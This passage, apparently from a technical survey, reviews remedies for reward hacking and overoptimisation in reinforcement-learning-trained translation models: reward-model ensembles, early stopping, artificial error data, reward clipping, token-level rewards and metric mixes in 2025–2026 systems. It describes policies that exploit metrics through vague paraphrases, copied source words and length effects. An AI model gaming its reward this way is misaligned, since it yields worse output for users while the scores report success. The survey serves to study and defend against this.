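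He et al. instead chose checkpoints by their performance on a separate development set. In their worst run, the chosen checkpoint still had the 18-point BLEURT loss on the test set. Quality had fallen from the start of training, so it would have been best not to train on that reward at all.

The signal used to decide when to stop training also has to be independent of the reward. A metric trained on the same WMT ratings as the reward model may not be. Human ratings of a few checkpoints are safer, if there are enough ratings to show where quality peaks.

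### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different errors, a translation that fools one of them may not fool the rest. With k reward models R₁ to R_k on the same scale, developers can use one of three rules:

- Mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- Worst case: the lowest of the k scores
- Variance-penalised: the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores

The last two rules penalise disagreement. In this invented example, λ is 0.1 and all scores run from 0 to 100:

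| Translation | Three reward models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and correct | 78, 80, 82 | 80 | 78 | 79.7 | 80 |
| Excellent but unusual | 95, 70, 90 | 85 | 70 | 73.3 | 90 |
| Faulty, one model fooled | 99, 72, 75 | 82 | 72 | 67.4 | 40 |
| Faulty, all models fooled | 90, 92, 91 | 91 | 90 | 90.9 | 10 |

The mean ranks the translation that one reward model overrated above the ordinary one. The other two rules correct this, but they also rank the excellent translation below the ordinary one, because the models' scores for it differ. All three rules rank the worst translation first, because the models all give it similarly high scores, which leaves no disagreement to penalise.

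Extra models also bring diminishing returns. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

In the earlier best-of-200 example, selecting with one noisy reward model gave translations with an average quality of 1.94. Averaging the scores of three models with unrelated errors would raise this to 2.38. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, three models would raise it to 2.13, and adding more models would not raise it above 2.24.

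Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found much the same for general language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. They also reduced it in PPO, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

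In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar text could give very different rewards once a policy had trained against one of them. Combining reward models helped, especially when they had been pre-trained separately rather than differing only in fine-tuning. But some faults survived because every model in the group overrated outputs that had them.

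Adding outdated reward models may not help. In Wolf and colleagues' refitting simulations, averaging reward models across rounds had no significant benefit, perhaps because the older models reintroduced errors that refitting had corrected.

### What raters thought of a mix of metrics

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports the most direct human test in translation. Neural metrics overestimated the quality of MBR translations relative to human ratings, even when the translations had been selected with a different neural metric. Human raters scored translations selected with several metrics together higher than those selected with a single metric.

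Because metrics use different scales, Kovacs and colleagues combined ranks instead of scores. Each metric ranks the candidate translations, and the system outputs the one with the best combined rank, which can be the average, median or worst of its ranks. A candidate that three metrics rank first, second and ninth has an average rank of 4, a median of 2 and a worst rank of 9. The worst-rank rule would therefore prefer a candidate that all three rank eighth.

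With 100 candidates, each added metric requires about 10,000 more comparisons per sentence. The result also applies only to choosing among finished candidates. A policy trained for thousands of updates against the same mix of metrics has many more chances to find translations that all of them score too high.

The choice of metrics also matters. A word-matching metric makes different errors from a neural one, but it may measure quality too poorly to help much. When Pombal and colleagues used MBR with BLEU for English–Chinese, COMET fell slightly and even BLEU fell, from 44.46 with greedy decoding to 44.34.

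### Training the reward model on bad translations

A developer can damage good translations automatically, for example by deleting a clause or swapping in the translation of another sentence. The damaged version is known to be worse than the original, so it can serve as the rejected example in a pairwise loss or receive a low score in a regression loss without anyone rating it. The developer can also generate thousands of examples of a fault that is too rare to show up in a random sample of rated translations.

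Tan and Monz note that both MetricX and xCOMET learned from artificial errors. Their comparison on ACES also includes MT-Ranker, which chooses the better of two translations and was also trained on artificial data. Of all the metrics, MT-Ranker scored best at detecting omissions (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) and worst on translations in the wrong language (−0.53). A metric trained this way can thus be strong on one type of error and weak on another, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the artificial data.

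BLEURT's high scores for the hotel review are another reason for caution about artificial training data, because its training had also included artificial sentence pairs. Artificial errors can teach a reward model only about the faults that someone thought to include, and a policy in training may produce others. To catch some faults, the reward model's input must also change, as with MetricX-24 and the target language.

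### Keeping the scores in a fixed range

To keep ReMedy's rewards r between −3 and 3, Tan and Monz added

0.1 · ( max(r − 3, 0)² + max(−3 − r, 0)² )

to the loss. For the 2-billion-parameter version, the average reward fell from 17.18 to 1.33 and the standard deviation from 5.37 to 0.50. Accuracy at ranking systems rose from 79.6% to 90.9%. For individual segments, which matter more in policy training, it rose only from 52.2% to 54.9%.

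The scale of the rewards also affects how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy, because the best policy depends on R/β. If a reward model's scores become ten times as spread out, the same β constrains the policy only a tenth as much. A developer who changes the reward model may therefore weaken the penalty without meaning to.

Tan and Monz then used ReMedy instead of xCOMET in the preference training of ALMA-13B, a translation model. On the WMT 2022 test set, BLEU rose from 28.6 to 29.8 and COMET-22 from 85.6 to 85.9. Even the xCOMET score was 0.1 points higher than after training on xCOMET. However, no one rated the translations, and they trained the model with CPO, whose output raters had marked down in the experiment by Ramos and colleagues.

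### Rewarding each part of a translation

A single score doesn't show which words caused a low reward. Token-level rewards do, and raters preferred them on longer texts but not on shorter ones. They have to be set with care. Ramos and colleagues took the error spans that xCOMET marked and turned them into rewards in five ways, with these results for English–French:

| Reward for a correct token, minor, major and critical error | COMET-22 |
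|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline, no reward | 86.01 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 85.87 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 | 85.97 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 82.20 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 85.90 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 87.17 |

Only one of the five versions beat the baseline, although all of them used the same reward model. The team attributes that version's success to the gradual steps between its reward values. But another version, with values from −1 to −8, had equally gradual steps and did no better than the baseline. Translation length may also matter. Because token rewards add up, a longer translation can score higher when they are all positive, and a shorter one can score higher when they are all negative. The team says clipping helps limit this length bias.

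The winning version also had an unexplained drop in chrF, from 67.6 to 60.1. The team attributes it to good translations that use different words from the reference, but different wording should also have lowered BLEU, which rose by about a point. Token-level rewards are also slow to compute, since xCOMET took nearly 400 times as long per token as BLEU.

### What recent translation systems combine

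Systems from 2025 and 2026 seldom rely on one score. *RIVAL* (2025) describes MT-R1-Zero, which mixes metric scores with fixed rules, and concludes from its review of defences against reward hacking that they work in several stages, with no single remedy doing the job. Two 2026 papers, *Translation with Thought* (2026) and *PEGRL* (2026), show how different these mixtures can be:

| System | Quality scores in the reward | Added protection |
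|---|---|---|
| *Translation with Thought* | COMET and BLEU | Format check and a penalty for repetition |
| *PEGRL* | A quality score for edited versions of the translation | Penalty for overlong output, and no reward for some unedited drafts |
| Liu and colleagues | MetricX-24 and word matching | Language check |
| TranslateGemma | MetricX, an error-marking model, chrF, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model | None beyond the mix itself |
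| Shy-hunyuan-MT | xCOMET and GEMBA | None that WMT's organisers list |

*Translation with Thought* added BLEU to its reward because BLEU fell rapidly when the policy trained only on COMET-type scores. The paper attributes the fall to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Adding BLEU makes both less rewarding, but it can also block real improvements. When Pombal and colleagues tested MBR with COMET on English–Chinese translation, BLEU fell by more than COMET rose. A reward that summed the two with equal weight would have fallen, even if raters would have preferred the new translations. BLEU also stops being an independent check once it is part of the reward.

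In *PEGRL*, the policy first translates a sentence and then edits its draft several times. The draft's reward is the average reward of its edited versions. If an edit changes nothing and the estimated quality is below 0.95, the reward is zero. This stops the policy from copying its draft, but it also penalises leaving a good translation unchanged if the metric underrates it.

The paper uses GRPO for training, which compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs from the same input. It proves that rewarding an edit's improvement over the draft is then equivalent to rewarding the quality of the edited text, because the draft's score is the same for the whole group and cancels out. An error that shifts every reward in the group equally also cancels out, so only errors that differ within a group can distort training.

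### How the remedies compare

Most human evaluations covered whole systems, so they rarely show how much a single remedy contributed. The exceptions are token-level rewards and the mix of metrics in MBR decoding.

| Remedy | Cause of the gap it addresses | Cost | Human test in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distribution shift, and selection that goes too far | Little computing, but some real improvement lost | Only as part of B-VMPO |
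| Human translations in the mix | Rare faults that spread through repeated training | A supply of good translations | Only as part of ReST |
| Early stopping | Overoptimisation late in training | An independent signal, ideally human ratings | No direct test; ReST's human scores suggest a benefit |
| Several metrics | Selection of translations that one metric overrates | Every metric has to score every candidate | Yes, for MBR: Kovacs and colleagues found an improvement |
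| Artificial bad translations | Known faults missing from the reward model's training data | Little, once someone has thought of the fault | Only as part of systems trained on MetricX or xCOMET |
| Limits on the reward's range | Unstable scores and weaker ranking of translations | Almost none | None with ReMedy as the reward |
| Token-level rewards | Sentence scores that don't show where the errors are | Much slower scoring and careful choice of values | Yes: better on longer texts, no clear gain on shorter ones |
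| Length and language rule | Obvious faults that the reward model overrates | Little, but unreliable for some languages | Only for the full method against its baseline |
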